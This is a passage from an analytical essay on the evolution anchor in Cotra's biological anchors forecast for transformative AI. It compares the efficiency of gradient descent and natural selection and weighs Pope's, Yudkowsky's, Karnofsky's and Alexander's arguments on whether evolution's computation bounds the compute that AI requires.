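The searches themselves differ in how much an engineer can learn from one trial. Suppose a neural network has *N* parameters. Gradient descent improves it as follows:

1. Run the network on an example and measure the error.
2. Work backwards through the network, using the chain rule from calculus, to find how much the error would change if each parameter rose slightly.
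3. Shift every parameter a little in whichever direction lowers the error.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. So for about three times the computation of a single trial, the engineer gets a slope for each of the *N* parameters.

Mutation and selection do without the slopes:

1. Change some parameters at random.
2. Run the changed network and record its score.
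3. Keep the changes if the score is better.

The score shows whether the changes helped overall, but not which of them helped. If a mutation improves one parameter and worsens another, selection keeps or discards both changes together.

The difference grows with the number of parameters. Take the simplest possible landscape, a round bowl in which the error is

*L* = ½ (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_N²)

and the best setting of every parameter θ is zero. The gradient points straight away from the bottom, so one step of the right length against it removes all the error. A random direction is nearly at right angles to the useful one when *N* is large. Even if the searcher moves to the lowest point along that direction, the step removes on average only 1/*N* of the remaining error. After *N* such steps, the error left is about

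(1 − 1/*N*)^*N* ≈ 37%

Gradient descent has little advantage over random trials when there are two parameters, but with a billion parameters, random search needs a billion trials to remove less than two thirds of an error that gradient descent removes in one step.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes the same gap using dog breeding. A breeder has to wait generations and hope for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts each weight on each training example.

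The bowl example makes gradient descent look better than it is, since real networks have long curved valleys that take many steps to follow. Natural populations also do better than a lone mutant, because sex reshuffles many variants at once. But even MacKay's limit of about √*G* bits per generation for a genome of *G* sites is far below what a gradient provides, which is one slope for every site.

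Gradient descent also needs a score that changes smoothly with the parameters, and many tasks don't provide one. For example, nobody can differentiate a company's success with respect to the wording of an email. In reinforcement learning, where a program acts and then receives a reward, the usual methods try random actions and make those from successful attempts more likely. A long attempt may produce only a single number at the end, which the method spreads over all the program's actions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. Gradient methods lose much of their advantage on such tasks.

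The post *Evolution is dumb and slow right* objects to the comparison itself. It accepts that evolution would be a poor algorithm to run on a computer, but argues that evolution is a physical process and doesn't have to run on one. This is a fair point about what evolution can do, but it doesn't support the assumption of equal efficiency, because an engineer using evolution's method on a computer still has to spend computation on every trial.

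### Hobbhahn's 3%

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) for giving the evolution anchor much less weight. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he would cut its weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. This is a strong argument against the equal-efficiency assumption. Engineers who can use gradients nearly always do, for the reason the bowl example illustrates. A forecaster who thinks the two methods are unlikely to be equally efficient should put little weight on an anchor based on that assumption.

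But Cotra already accounts for some of this inefficiency. Her distribution for the evolution anchor is centred on about 10^41 FLOP, but she skews it towards lower values to allow for the possibility that engineers need much less compute than evolution did. A forecaster who keeps that distribution and also cuts the anchor's weight for the same reason counts some of the inefficiency twice.

The efficiency of gradient descent is also no evidence that any setting of a current architecture's parameters would produce a human-level mind. Someone who shares Jennifer Lin's doubts about the search space could agree with everything Hobbhahn says about algorithms and still expect a very large compute requirement. But their reason would be ignorance about architectures, and would have little to do with evolution's 10^41 FLOP.

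### Selection makes a modest comeback

In 2025 several teams got better results from selection-like methods than the bowl would suggest. One such method, evolution strategies, makes a population of slightly different networks by adding random noise to the parameters, scores each one, and then moves the original network towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + *a* × (1/*n*) × Σ *R*ᵢεᵢ

Here θ stands for all the parameters, *n* is the population size, εᵢ is the noise added to copy *i*, *R*ᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, and *a* sets the step size. The method needs no backward pass.

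In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues tried evolution strategies on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The success rate of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from about 31% to about 67%, compared with roughly 55% for two standard reinforcement learning methods. The population had only 30 members, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters.

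Thirty random trials were enough to choose a direction among 7 billion, probably because gradient descent had already taught the model to read, do arithmetic and follow instructions. Getting better at one puzzle may depend on relatively few of those directions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi et al., 2023) offers a theory of this kind, in which the number of trials needed depends on how many directions affect the error, not on the total number of parameters. The experiment also compared random trials with reinforcement learning, which had to learn from the same limited reward signal.

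Training a model from scratch is harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues found a more efficient way to generate the noise, which made training with large populations about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters. They also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients, using populations in the hundreds of thousands.

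AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps selection but replaces blind mutation with changes suggested by Gemini language models. It stores a collection of computer programs and gives some of the better ones to the models to modify. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and those that score well can become parents of later programs. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

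AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions from its language models, whereas FunSearch, a similar but earlier DeepMind system with a weaker model, needed millions. A model trained on a lot of code proposes changes that a competent programmer might try, so far fewer trials are wasted. But producing those suggestions first required the computation to train Gemini, by gradient descent, on text that people wrote. The method also works only where a program can check the answer quickly.

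These results show that selection can be worth using where gradients are unavailable or poor. They do not support the idea that engineers will need as much computation as natural selection did, because in the most impressive cases selection started with a model that gradient descent had already trained.

### What plays the part of evolution?

So far the comparison has been between evolution and the training run, because both end with a working mind. But training also resembles the learning that animals do during their lives. Evolution may be more like the work of AI researchers, who try out architectures and learning rules and keep the good ones.

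In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues for separating the two processes. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in AI abilities, which some people expect because human abilities jumped so quickly by evolutionary standards. Pope thinks the human jump had a special cause. In most species, everything a generation learns is lost when it dies, and selection then makes a small change to the species' genes.

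Pope gives a rough estimate of the imbalance. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution. Human culture then let people pass some of that learning to the next generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, Pope estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. These numbers are guesses, and an update to a brain differs in kind from a change in gene frequencies. But the imbalance is so large that better numbers would hardly affect the conclusion.

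Pope was writing about sudden jumps, but his argument also bears on the evolution anchor. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP measures the activity of nervous systems, and nearly all of it took place within individual animals' lifetimes. A nematode that performs 10,000 FLOP/s for two or three weeks performs about 10^10 FLOP in its life, so the total equals about 10^31 worm lives, and each new worm had to start learning from scratch.

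No sensible developer would use computation this way. Pope points out that developers get more from one large training run than from millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so it didn't have to repeat the full run to tune the design. Researchers have also built systems with one learning process inside another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that loop.

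Pope's argument is slightly overstated if it implies that every lost lifetime is wasted. Animals must live for selection to test their genes, and researchers also train models that they later discard. Pope doubted that all the computation OpenAI used to tune GPT-4 would equal that of the final training run. Experiments have since taken a larger share, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. Even so, a lab whose experiments used ten times as much computation as its final run would be far below evolution's ratio of a billion to one.

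Steven Byrnes drew a similar distinction in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He expects people to write the learning algorithm and automated search to adjust a few of its settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. He thinks such a search does not support the evolution analogy, because people will already have done most of the design.

### What fits in a genome

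The size of the genome supports this division. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and the genome can hold about 6 × 10^9 bits. That is at most one bit per 16,000 synapses, so the genome can't contain a list of their strengths. It has to work more like source code, with rules for growing a brain, rough wiring plans, and instructions for how experience should change the connections. Those rules can still build in a good deal, since a newborn foal walks within hours, too soon to have learned by trial and error.

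If the genome corresponds to code, then training corresponds to a lifetime of learning. A reply to *No human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, which had called evolution the brain's training, recommends this reading and the calculation that goes with it. Multiply the brain's speed by about a billion seconds, or 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is the basis of Cotra's lifetime anchor. Her central estimate of 10^28 FLOP is four orders of magnitude higher, which allows for training methods much less efficient than a child's learning. Some such allowance is clearly necessary, because PaLM used more than 10^24 FLOP in 2022 and was trained on thousands of times more language than a person hears while growing up, but was nowhere near as capable as a 32-year-old.

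A child learns with a system that evolution has already shaped, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the computation that shaping it took. Researchers have to find a learning system as good, or make up for a worse one with more data and computation. This is probably the best reason not to simply replace 10^41 with 10^24.

The genome anchor tries to include the cost of finding the learning system, by having the training run search for something the size of a genome, about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. Cotra estimates training computation for this anchor and for the neural network anchors with the formula

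training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

where *F* is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, *H* is the horizon in subjective seconds, *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and α describe how many lessons a model with that many parameters needs. She uses probability distributions for these quantities, but a simple case shows where the size of the answer comes from. Let the model need one lesson per parameter (*K* = α = 1), and let each lesson take 10^8 seconds, or about three years:

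10^16 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 7.5 × 10^32 FLOP

That is close to her central estimate of 10^33.

The genome anchor's model would be unlike any neural network in use. Cotra estimates that a transformative network of the usual kind would perform between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. The genome anchor's model would perform about 13 million. It would have to be a compact program that unfolds into something much larger, as a genome does, and nobody has shown that gradient descent could train such a program over horizons of several years. The anchor combines evolution's compact search space and slow feedback with the efficiency of modern training, and it isn't obvious that an engineer could do the same.

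### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

In the interview with Patel, Karpathy compared evolution with pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a model a reasonable starting point before it learns from rewards. A zebra can run after its mother minutes after birth because evolution has prepared its brain. A language model did not evolve, so pretraining has to prepare it instead.

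Patel objected that evolution provides an algorithm for gaining knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, because the model picks up facts and also develops general abilities, such as learning a new task from a few examples in its input. He suspected that the facts might even get in the way, and hoped researchers would learn to remove much of the remembered knowledge while keeping the abilities.

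Karpathy's comparison concerns the role of pretraining, and it would be a mistake to use it to estimate how much computation evolution's work would take. Pretraining can fill part of evolution's role with perhaps 1/10^17 of the computation because it imitates text by people whose brains had already evolved, while natural selection worked without examples.

Others would drop evolution from the comparison. One participant in the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that brains are a better guide than evolution to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The argument for using evolution is that selection and gradient descent both discover complicated structures that nobody engineered. The participant agrees that they do, but replies that current architectures strongly favour shallow circuits, which have relatively few steps in sequence,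 so people have already narrowed what training can find.

The choice of counterpart changes which fact about biology a forecaster should look up:

| What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a lifetime | Relevant biological quantity | Cotra's central estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | Running a candidate model to test it | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |
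| A training run that searches for a compact learning system | Years of simulated life before each piece of feedback | Size of the genome, speed of the brain and length of a life | 10^33 |
| Researchers' search for architectures and learning rules | The training run | Computation by one brain up to adulthood | 10^28 |

More than one row can apply. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe brains as the product of both natural selection and online learning (learning from experience as it arrives). AI development also has two levels, and pretraining seems to serve some of the functions of each. Cotra also allows for a mixture in her neural network anchors. She gives weight to horizons of several years partly because natural selection may have shaped some important human abilities with feedback that came only once a generation.

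If researchers do most of what evolution did, their thinking largely replaces the computation that the 10^41 FLOP estimate measures. A researcher who reads a paper and decides that an architecture won't work avoids a training run, and counting operations in worms' nervous systems is no way to estimate how often that will happen.

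## Does the argument need evolution to be a designer?

A forecaster can treat evolution as an existence proof, an upper bound or a best estimate. None of these uses assumes that natural selection is a designer, so pointing out that it isn't one does not directly refute any of them. The objection can still weaken an argument by making another of its premises less likely, and how much it does so depends on which use the forecaster makes of evolution.

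The table shows how the main objections affect each use. An objection "defeats" a use if the conclusion no longer follows from what happened on Earth. It "raises" or "lowers" the number if the conclusion still follows, but with a total higher or lower than 10^41 FLOP. It "misses" if the use doesn't depend on the disputed claim.

| Objection | Existence proof | Upper bound | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
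| Selection has no foresight and no goal | Misses | Misses | Lowers the number by an unknown amount |
| Organisms are makeshift and full of by-products | Misses | Misses | Lowers the number if engineers can avoid the waste |
| Selection does not reliably raise fitness | Misses | Defeats it if the conditions for improvement would not recur | Defeats it on the same condition |
| Selection was not aiming at intelligence | Misses | Misses | Lowers the number |
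| Success took luck | Misses | Raises the number, perhaps without limit | Raises the number |
| The count leaves out the environment | Misses | Raises the number | Raises the number |
| Nobody can describe the space of brain designs | Misses | Defeats it if the programmer's space contains no workable design | Defeats it on the same condition |
| Gradient descent learns more from each trial than mutation does | Misses | Misses | Lowers the number |

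None of these objections refutes the existence proof, and neither does Roli and colleagues' claim that no algorithm can be a general intelligence. However, if evolution produced intelligence only through extraordinary luck, that would undermine Chalmers's further conclusion that AI will arrive "before long".

The best estimate, 10^41 FLOP, needs corrections both upward and downward. These might cancel, as Cotra assumes, and leave the estimate about right. But that would be a coincidence, and a forecaster could not discover it by estimating the number of worms.

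### A blind process succeeded

Evolution's lack of foresight can seem to help the forecaster, as it does in Chalmers's argument. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary Hans Moravec makes this argument, saying that "a blind alien god with zero foresight" turned a chimp's brain into a general intelligence by accident. Once people have as much computation as evolution needed, he reasons, working out how to arrange it shouldn't be very hard.

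The argument is plausible because an engineer has every option that a blind process has, and more. She can change programs at random and keep the better ones, or she can use a cleverer method.

Yudkowsky replies that by this reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to matching spiders' agility and eyesight. Researchers can have enough computation for a task without knowing how to use it.

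The argument also assumes that engineers differ from evolution only in having foresight. A river cut the Grand Canyon without foresight, but it doesn't follow that engineers could cut another cheaply, because the river had millions of years and an enormous amount of water. Evolution had a whole planet on which to test animals, and engineers have to pay for whatever they use instead.

Some people draw a stronger lesson, that researchers may not need any deep theory of intelligence. In an online discussion of AI timelines, one participant observed that evolution produced general intelligence without doing any philosophy. But evolution also had about 17 orders of magnitude more computation than the people who trained PaLM. Researchers with much less computation have to make up the difference, and understanding the problem is an obvious way to do it.

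### No common measure

Evolution's lack of foresight can also weaken the forecaster's argument. If one company used 1,000 tonnes of steel to build a bridge, a rival planning a similar bridge can expect to need roughly as much, because both companies pay for their steel and try not to waste it.

No designer chose to use the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's estimate. Selection does limit how much energy an animal uses on its brain, but food and space determined how many animals there were, and nothing kept the total down to what the search for a human brain required. The total is so large because there were a great many worms, so it isn't evidence of how much computation it takes to produce a mind in the way that the cost of the first bridge is evidence of what a bridge costs.

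Brains and chips also perform operations differently. Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do most of its work in parallel. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps a second. A sequential machine can do 1,000 parallel operations one at a time, but a parallel machine cannot do 1,000 sequential operations at once if each depends on the result of the one before. For some tasks, then, a FLOP on a chip is much more useful than one in a nervous system.

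These differences are a serious problem for the best estimate, which assumes that evolution and engineers get about the same result from the same computation. They are less of a problem for the upper bound, which uses evolution only as evidence that a certain amount of computation can be enough to produce intelligence. That evidence doesn't depend on how efficiently evolution searched. But applying it to engineers does assume that evolution wasn't unusually lucky, that the engineers' problem is no harder, and that they can carry out a similar search.

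### What an upper bound needs

For evolution's computation to be an upper bound on what engineers need, three things must be true:

- evolution's success was not a fluke;
- a rerun could reproduce everything that mattered for the amount of computation counted;
- people would know how to set up the rerun.

None of these requires a designer, and each could be false.

If evolution needed some luck to succeed, the forecaster can raise the estimate of total computation to allow for more attempts, as Erdil does. This works only if there is a limit to how lucky evolution was, and the forecaster can't infer that limit from the dates of the evolutionary steps on Earth.

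A rerun of evolution would reproduce everything that mattered only if the compute estimate included all of it. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), on whether anyone could replicate evolution on a computer in practice, lists the number of generations, population sizes, the storage and processing of DNA, and the activity of neurons. If DNA processing in cells also contributed to the evolution of intelligence, a simulation that used Cotra's 10^41 FLOP on neurons would omit part of what produced it.

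Another participant in the discussion of timelines warned against simplifying the rest of the simulation to save computation. He accepted that evolution is brute force in some sense, but thought it also relied on the structure of the genome and on relationships between species, and that it searched many dimensions of design at once. A programmer who simplifies the process may unknowingly remove some of those dimensions.

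A faster computer does not solve the problem of how to set up the rerun. Hannun points out that several key components of an evolutionary process already existed by the time large multicellular organisms appeared. A programmer who starts the simulation there avoids the computation that produced those components but has to supply them by hand. If she specifies them badly, she may create a barrier that the real process never faced.

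Holden Karnofsky, who defends the upper bound, agrees that this could go wrong. In his post on Cold Takes, he writes that developers must find a way to give an AI a huge number of tries at the important task, and that doing so may prove prohibitively difficult.

Since all three conditions must hold, a forecaster can be fairly confident of each and still doubt the bound. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%. If a condition fails, evolution no longer shows that 10^41 FLOP is enough, but some quite different method might still need far less, so the remaining 49% is not the probability that AI will need more than 10^41 FLOP.

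### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky published his dialogue in December 2021, partly in response to Cotra's report. It begins with Moravec's 1988 forecast that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had estimated from the retina that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

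Yudkowsky explains the failure by splitting the forecast into three quantities:

- the computing power available each year;
- what people know about cognition and algorithms;
- the computing power that AI requires at a given level of knowledge.

Moravec could plot only the computation available. The computation required for AI must fall as people learn more, and will at some point drop below the computation available, but nobody can say when without knowing how fast knowledge will grow and how much computation is required at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks neither can be learned from biology.

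Later in the dialogue, a character from about 2006 adds up all the operations that brains performed before modern humans appeared, and concludes that AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky uses 10^43 operations, though he says he has forgotten the exact figure. This is a hundred times Cotra's total, but Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on its size.

Yudkowsky objects that the same reasoning would work for energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their operations seems more reasonable only because we know less about that difference. He considers the 10^43 figure irrelevant because the way researchers invent and train AI programs differs even more from natural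 selection.

The analogy works against the best estimate. It is weaker against an upper bound, because 20 watts is only enough to run a human brain, not to produce one. The energy version of the evolution anchor would be the total energy that evolution used, and it is not absurd to think that engineers could create intelligence with that much.

Yudkowsky also argues that the estimate based on evolution's total computation was predictably too high. Its main attraction was that it assumed a method someone could follow without knowing how to design a mind. People rarely lose knowledge, so they were always likely to find methods that needed less computation, even if nobody in 2006 could have predicted that the method would be gradient descent.

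In the dialogue, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy argues that if someone will probably find a way to build AI with less compute, the biological estimate should at least be a soft upper bound. If it isn't one, he asks, how can Yudkowsky know that it is too high? Yudkowsky admits that the objection is partly fair and separates his two claims. He thinks the forecasting method tells us very little about dates, and he has other reasons for thinking that Cotra's dates are too late. The claims are compatible, since one way of building AI may fail completely while a different one that needs less compute works.

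He then offers an alternative for people who insist on using biology, which is to treat evolution's total and the computation needed to run one brain as two ends of a scale. In 1960, when people knew very little about minds, a giant evolutionary tournament on an unlimited computer might have been the way to get one with the least computation. He estimates that gradient descent has since cut the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, towards the single-brain end, and later discoveries should cut it further. He doesn't think much of this argument, and calls both ends bad anchors. But it explains why evolution's total should become less relevant as engineers learn more.

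### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky accepts much of this criticism. He writes on Cold Takes that the biological anchors method "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by simple trial and error on a gigantic scale, and that they almost certainly won't. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general, with no single decisive training run. He also accepts that computation is probably not the only obstacle.

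Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's method with a climate model, which is meant to include every major factor and predict a particular temperature. Her method leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so it can't pinpoint a year. He uses it to decide which probabilities he could defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with | What Cotra's model suggests developers could afford |
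|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough computation in some plausible scenarios |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Training a model ten times the size of a human brain on very demanding tasks |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | As many computations as all animals in history |

The evolution anchor affects only his figure for 2100, which he also bases on the amount of time available. When he wrote, 2100 was about 80 years away, longer than programmable digital computers had existed.

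The method doesn't need to predict how developers will build AI. Epoch AI explains that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a "soft upper bound" on AI's arrival date. If someone finds a cheaper approach, AI will arrive sooner.

This works only if the brute-force route would succeed, which Yudkowsky doubts. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky agreed that the exact design probably wouldn't be enough, but thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it. They therefore disagree mainly about whether people know how to set up the training, and much less about whether evolution resembles engineering.

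Karnofsky also replied to the comparison with energy. In a reply quoted in Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he says he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence supported it, for example if AI systems improved reliably as they used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at around an insect's power consumption. He thinks the evidence for computation looks something like this.

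This is a good defence of comparing AI models with brains of various sizes. It applies less easily to the evolution anchor, because nobody has a similar series of observations in which AI acquired a worm's abilities when its training computation reached the total that worms took to evolve, and then an insect's at the total for insects. For evolution, Karnofsky relies on the more general claim that people can use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did. He said it was perfectly reasonable to reject 10^43 operations as a median estimate, so he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the number has any use at all, rather than about the best estimate.

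A bound of this sort also works in only one direction. Karnofsky said that the method gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no positive reason to change their minds.

### Alexander's moonship

In Alexander's comparison with the growth of ships, which Ahuja and Schmidt borrowed, a Victorian scientist wants to predict when the first spaceship will be built. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and decides that a ship as big as the Moon could do so too. Alexander starts with the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858 and about 200 metres long, and assumes that ships double in length every 18 years. He gives the Moon a diameter of 350 kilometres, about a tenth of the true figure. Ships need 10.8 doublings to reach that length, which puts the first spaceship in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to get this result.

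Alexander's Victorian scientist measured the wrong thing, but Alexander considers a reply on Cotra's behalf. Computation and understanding can substitute for each other to some extent. Someone with no idea how to build a mind could rerun evolution, and someone with no idea how to play Go could examine every possible game. On this view, better algorithms do what was already possible with less computation. But the Victorian scientist could make the same argument, since someone could always stand the 350-kilometre ship on its end and climb it into space.

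The joke shows that a bound can be correct but useless for predicting a date. A ship that tall would reach space, and extrapolating the trend gives one in 2052, but people reached space in 1961 in a capsule a few metres across.

Alexander doubts that the evolution anchor's total matters "except as an extreme upper bound", since the evolution of Australia's marsupials presumably wasn't necessary for human intelligence. The arguments of Yudkowsky's he found most persuasive were that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all, and that AI is more likely to advance through unpredictable changes of method than through steady improvement. But he noticed that earlier forecasters such as Moravec had expected AI too soon. Yudkowsky was predicting that Cotra's forecast would turn out to be too late, which is harder to support from their failures.

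Two things nevertheless persuaded Alexander that the report was worth something. One was a set of comparisons between natural and engineered products, which usually differ by no more than a few orders of magnitude. The other was Carl Shulman's view that researchers tend to find the right methods once they have enough computation to experiment with.

Shulman's view offers another way to defend an upper bound, as Vanessa Kosoy noted in a comment that Alexander quotes. If researchers always find something close to the best algorithm for the computation they have, they will match biology once they have as much computation as it uses, or sooner if biology's algorithm is not the best. This argument does not require anyone to rerun evolution, but it relies heavily on researchers' ability to find good algorithms. Kosoy was also suspicious of the assumption that performance would rise smoothly across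 very different algorithms.

Computer chess provides some evidence. Paul Christiano compared the winner of the 1995 world computer championship with a modern program and found that modern software would have cut the spending on computation needed to win by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of well over 1,000. Hardware therefore contributed more to reaching the 1995 standard. But programs from 1995 could not have reached the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of hardware. Mark Xu suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more computation helps and beyond which it adds little.

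If Xu is right, an upper bound from evolution requires simulated selection to keep producing more capable organisms until they reach human intelligence. Natural selection did this on Earth, but simulations such as Avida have tended to stop at a much lower level of complexity.

Alexander concluded that he did "not make an update of literally zero" on reading Cotra's report. He saw little need to change his mind because he already expected AI at about the date she gave. By 2026, when he wrote *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he no longer thought a forecast centred on the 2050s was plausible.

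### Is the bound too high to matter?

A reader who replied to Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky would probably accept an upper bound from evolution if someone could calculate it properly. The bound would have to be the amount of computation needed to simulate all of evolution in enough detail to capture whatever mattered. But nobody knows how much detail that is, and the reader expected the total to be too large to help forecast dates.

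Karnofsky answered that Cotra's model gives the evolution anchor about a 50% chance of producing transformative AI this century, so its estimate of 10^41 operations can't be too large to matter. This is true of the model, but only because the model doesn't require anyone to be able to perform 10^41 operations first.

Her assumptions make it possible to check. Alexander reports that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that Cotra assumes economic growth of 3% a year. If the price of computation falls by the full six orders of magnitude, a dollar will buy 10^23 FLOP. The American economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020, so 1% of it in 2100 would be roughly $2 trillion:

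2 × 10^12 dollars × 10^23 FLOP per dollar = 2 × 10^35 FLOP

That is 500,000 times less than Cotra's total for evolution. The model closes most of the gap by allowing algorithms to become up to 100,000 times more efficient, which brings effective compute to 2 × 10^40 FLOP. When Karnofsky writes that developers will be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history performed, he must be counting effective compute, because an actual rerun of evolution would still take far more compute than they could afford.

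The forecast for 2100 therefore depends both on evolution being repeatable and on engineers becoming vastly better than natural selection at using computation. Evolution's lack of foresight is a reason to expect some improvement, but we can't infer from it whether the factor will be 100 or 100,000.

The physical scale is also daunting. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply noted that a hypothetical computer built around the Sun could perform about 10^43 operations a year. That calculation assumes rather inefficient chips, and Cotra's total is a hundred times smaller, at 10^41 FLOP. But even with the efficiency of an Nvidia H100, that much computation would take more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun in 10,000 years.

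Another participant argued that a limit can be informative even if nobody ever gets near it. Suppose every country bans AI experiments that use more than ten times the computation of the largest existing system, and someone then proves that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI. The ban prevents anyone from using that much, but you should still expect human-level AI sooner, because if a hundred times is enough, ten times may be enough too, or may become so after a decade or so of research.

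An opponent replied that the example works only if the gap is small. Programmers often make an existing method ten times more efficient. Improvements of many orders of magnitude usually come from switching to a different kind of algorithm, and the amount of computation the old method needed is then a poor guide to how much the new one needs.

A third argument treats the bound as one end of a range. If you know only that the requirement lies between today's largest training runs and some upper limit, you might spread your probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. Each order of magnitude then gets 5% if there are 20 of them, or 2.5% if there are 40.

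PaLM's training computation and Cotra's 10^41 FLOP are nearly 17 orders of magnitude apart, so if probability were spread evenly, each order of magnitude would get about 6%. With the 10^60 FLOP that comes from counting atoms, the gap is nearly 36 orders of magnitude, and each would get a little under 3%. The unknown level of detail therefore shifts the upper estimate by 19 orders of magnitude but changes the probability of success at the next tenfold increase by only a factor of about two.

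The opponent objected that there is no reason for a limit taken from a different algorithm to apply to neural networks. They might reach human-level intelligence long before 10^41 FLOP, or stop improving and never reach it. Spreading probability evenly over the range is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only its two ends. People who have seen how AI models improve with more computation know much more, and evolution's total gives them little reason to change their estimates.

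## How much does the evolution estimate move a forecast, and how have the forecasts fared?

The evolution estimate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing Cotra's forecast much, because evolution has only 10% of the weight. Epoch AI gives the combined result as an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The model's median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

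### A tenth of the weight

Because the forecast is a weighted sum of the anchors' probabilities, changing only the evolution anchor changes the forecast for year *y* by

Δ*P*(*y*) = 0.1 × Δ*P*_evolution(*y*)

A probability can't change by more than 100 percentage points, so the forecast for any year can't change by more than 10.

The evolution anchor can usually move the forecast by less than its full weight. By Karnofsky's account, the model gives about a 50% chance that the anchor's requirement will be met this century, so the anchor contributes 5 of the 78 percentage points in the forecast for 2100. The forecast would drop to 73% if the requirement turned out to be hopelessly large, and rise to 83% if it turned out to be trivially small.

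For 2050, the anchor's contribution takes a rough calculation. On Cotra's assumptions, her spending limit of 1% of GDP would be about $500 billion by then, and a dollar would buy 4 × 10^20 FLOP:

5 × 10^11 dollars × 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar = 2 × 10^32 FLOP

Cotra also assumes that better algorithms halve the evolution requirement every two years. This reduces the requirement by a factor of about 33,000 by 2050, which brings effective compute to 7 × 10^36 FLOP.

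The table turns this into probabilities by treating the requirement as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The curve has a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude and gives a 50% chance in 2100. The results are approximate because Cotra's own distribution is lopsided.

| Change to the evolution requirement | Anchor's own chance by 2050 | Anchor's own chance by 2100 | Forecast for 2050 | Forecast for 2100 |
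|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| A million times higher, Erdil's largest correction for luck | 3% | 12% | 45% | 74% |
| So high that nobody can ever afford it | 0% | 0% | 45% | 73% |
| Ten orders of magnitude lower, Shulman and Bostrom's middle figure for savings | 90% | 98% | 54% | 83% |

Raising the evolution estimate a millionfold has nearly the same effect on the forecast as making it infinite. Either change would delay the median by only about two years, because the forecast probability rises by roughly 1.5 percentage points a year around 2050.

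Changing the evolution anchor's weight doesn't move the forecast much either. Lowering it from 10% to Hobbhahn's 3%, and dividing the seven points among the other five anchors in proportion to their existing weights, raises the forecast to about 49% for 2050 and 81% for 2100.

Cotra's other assumptions matter far more. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the alternative forecasts in her report, which differ by half a century in their medians:

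| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

### The top of the range

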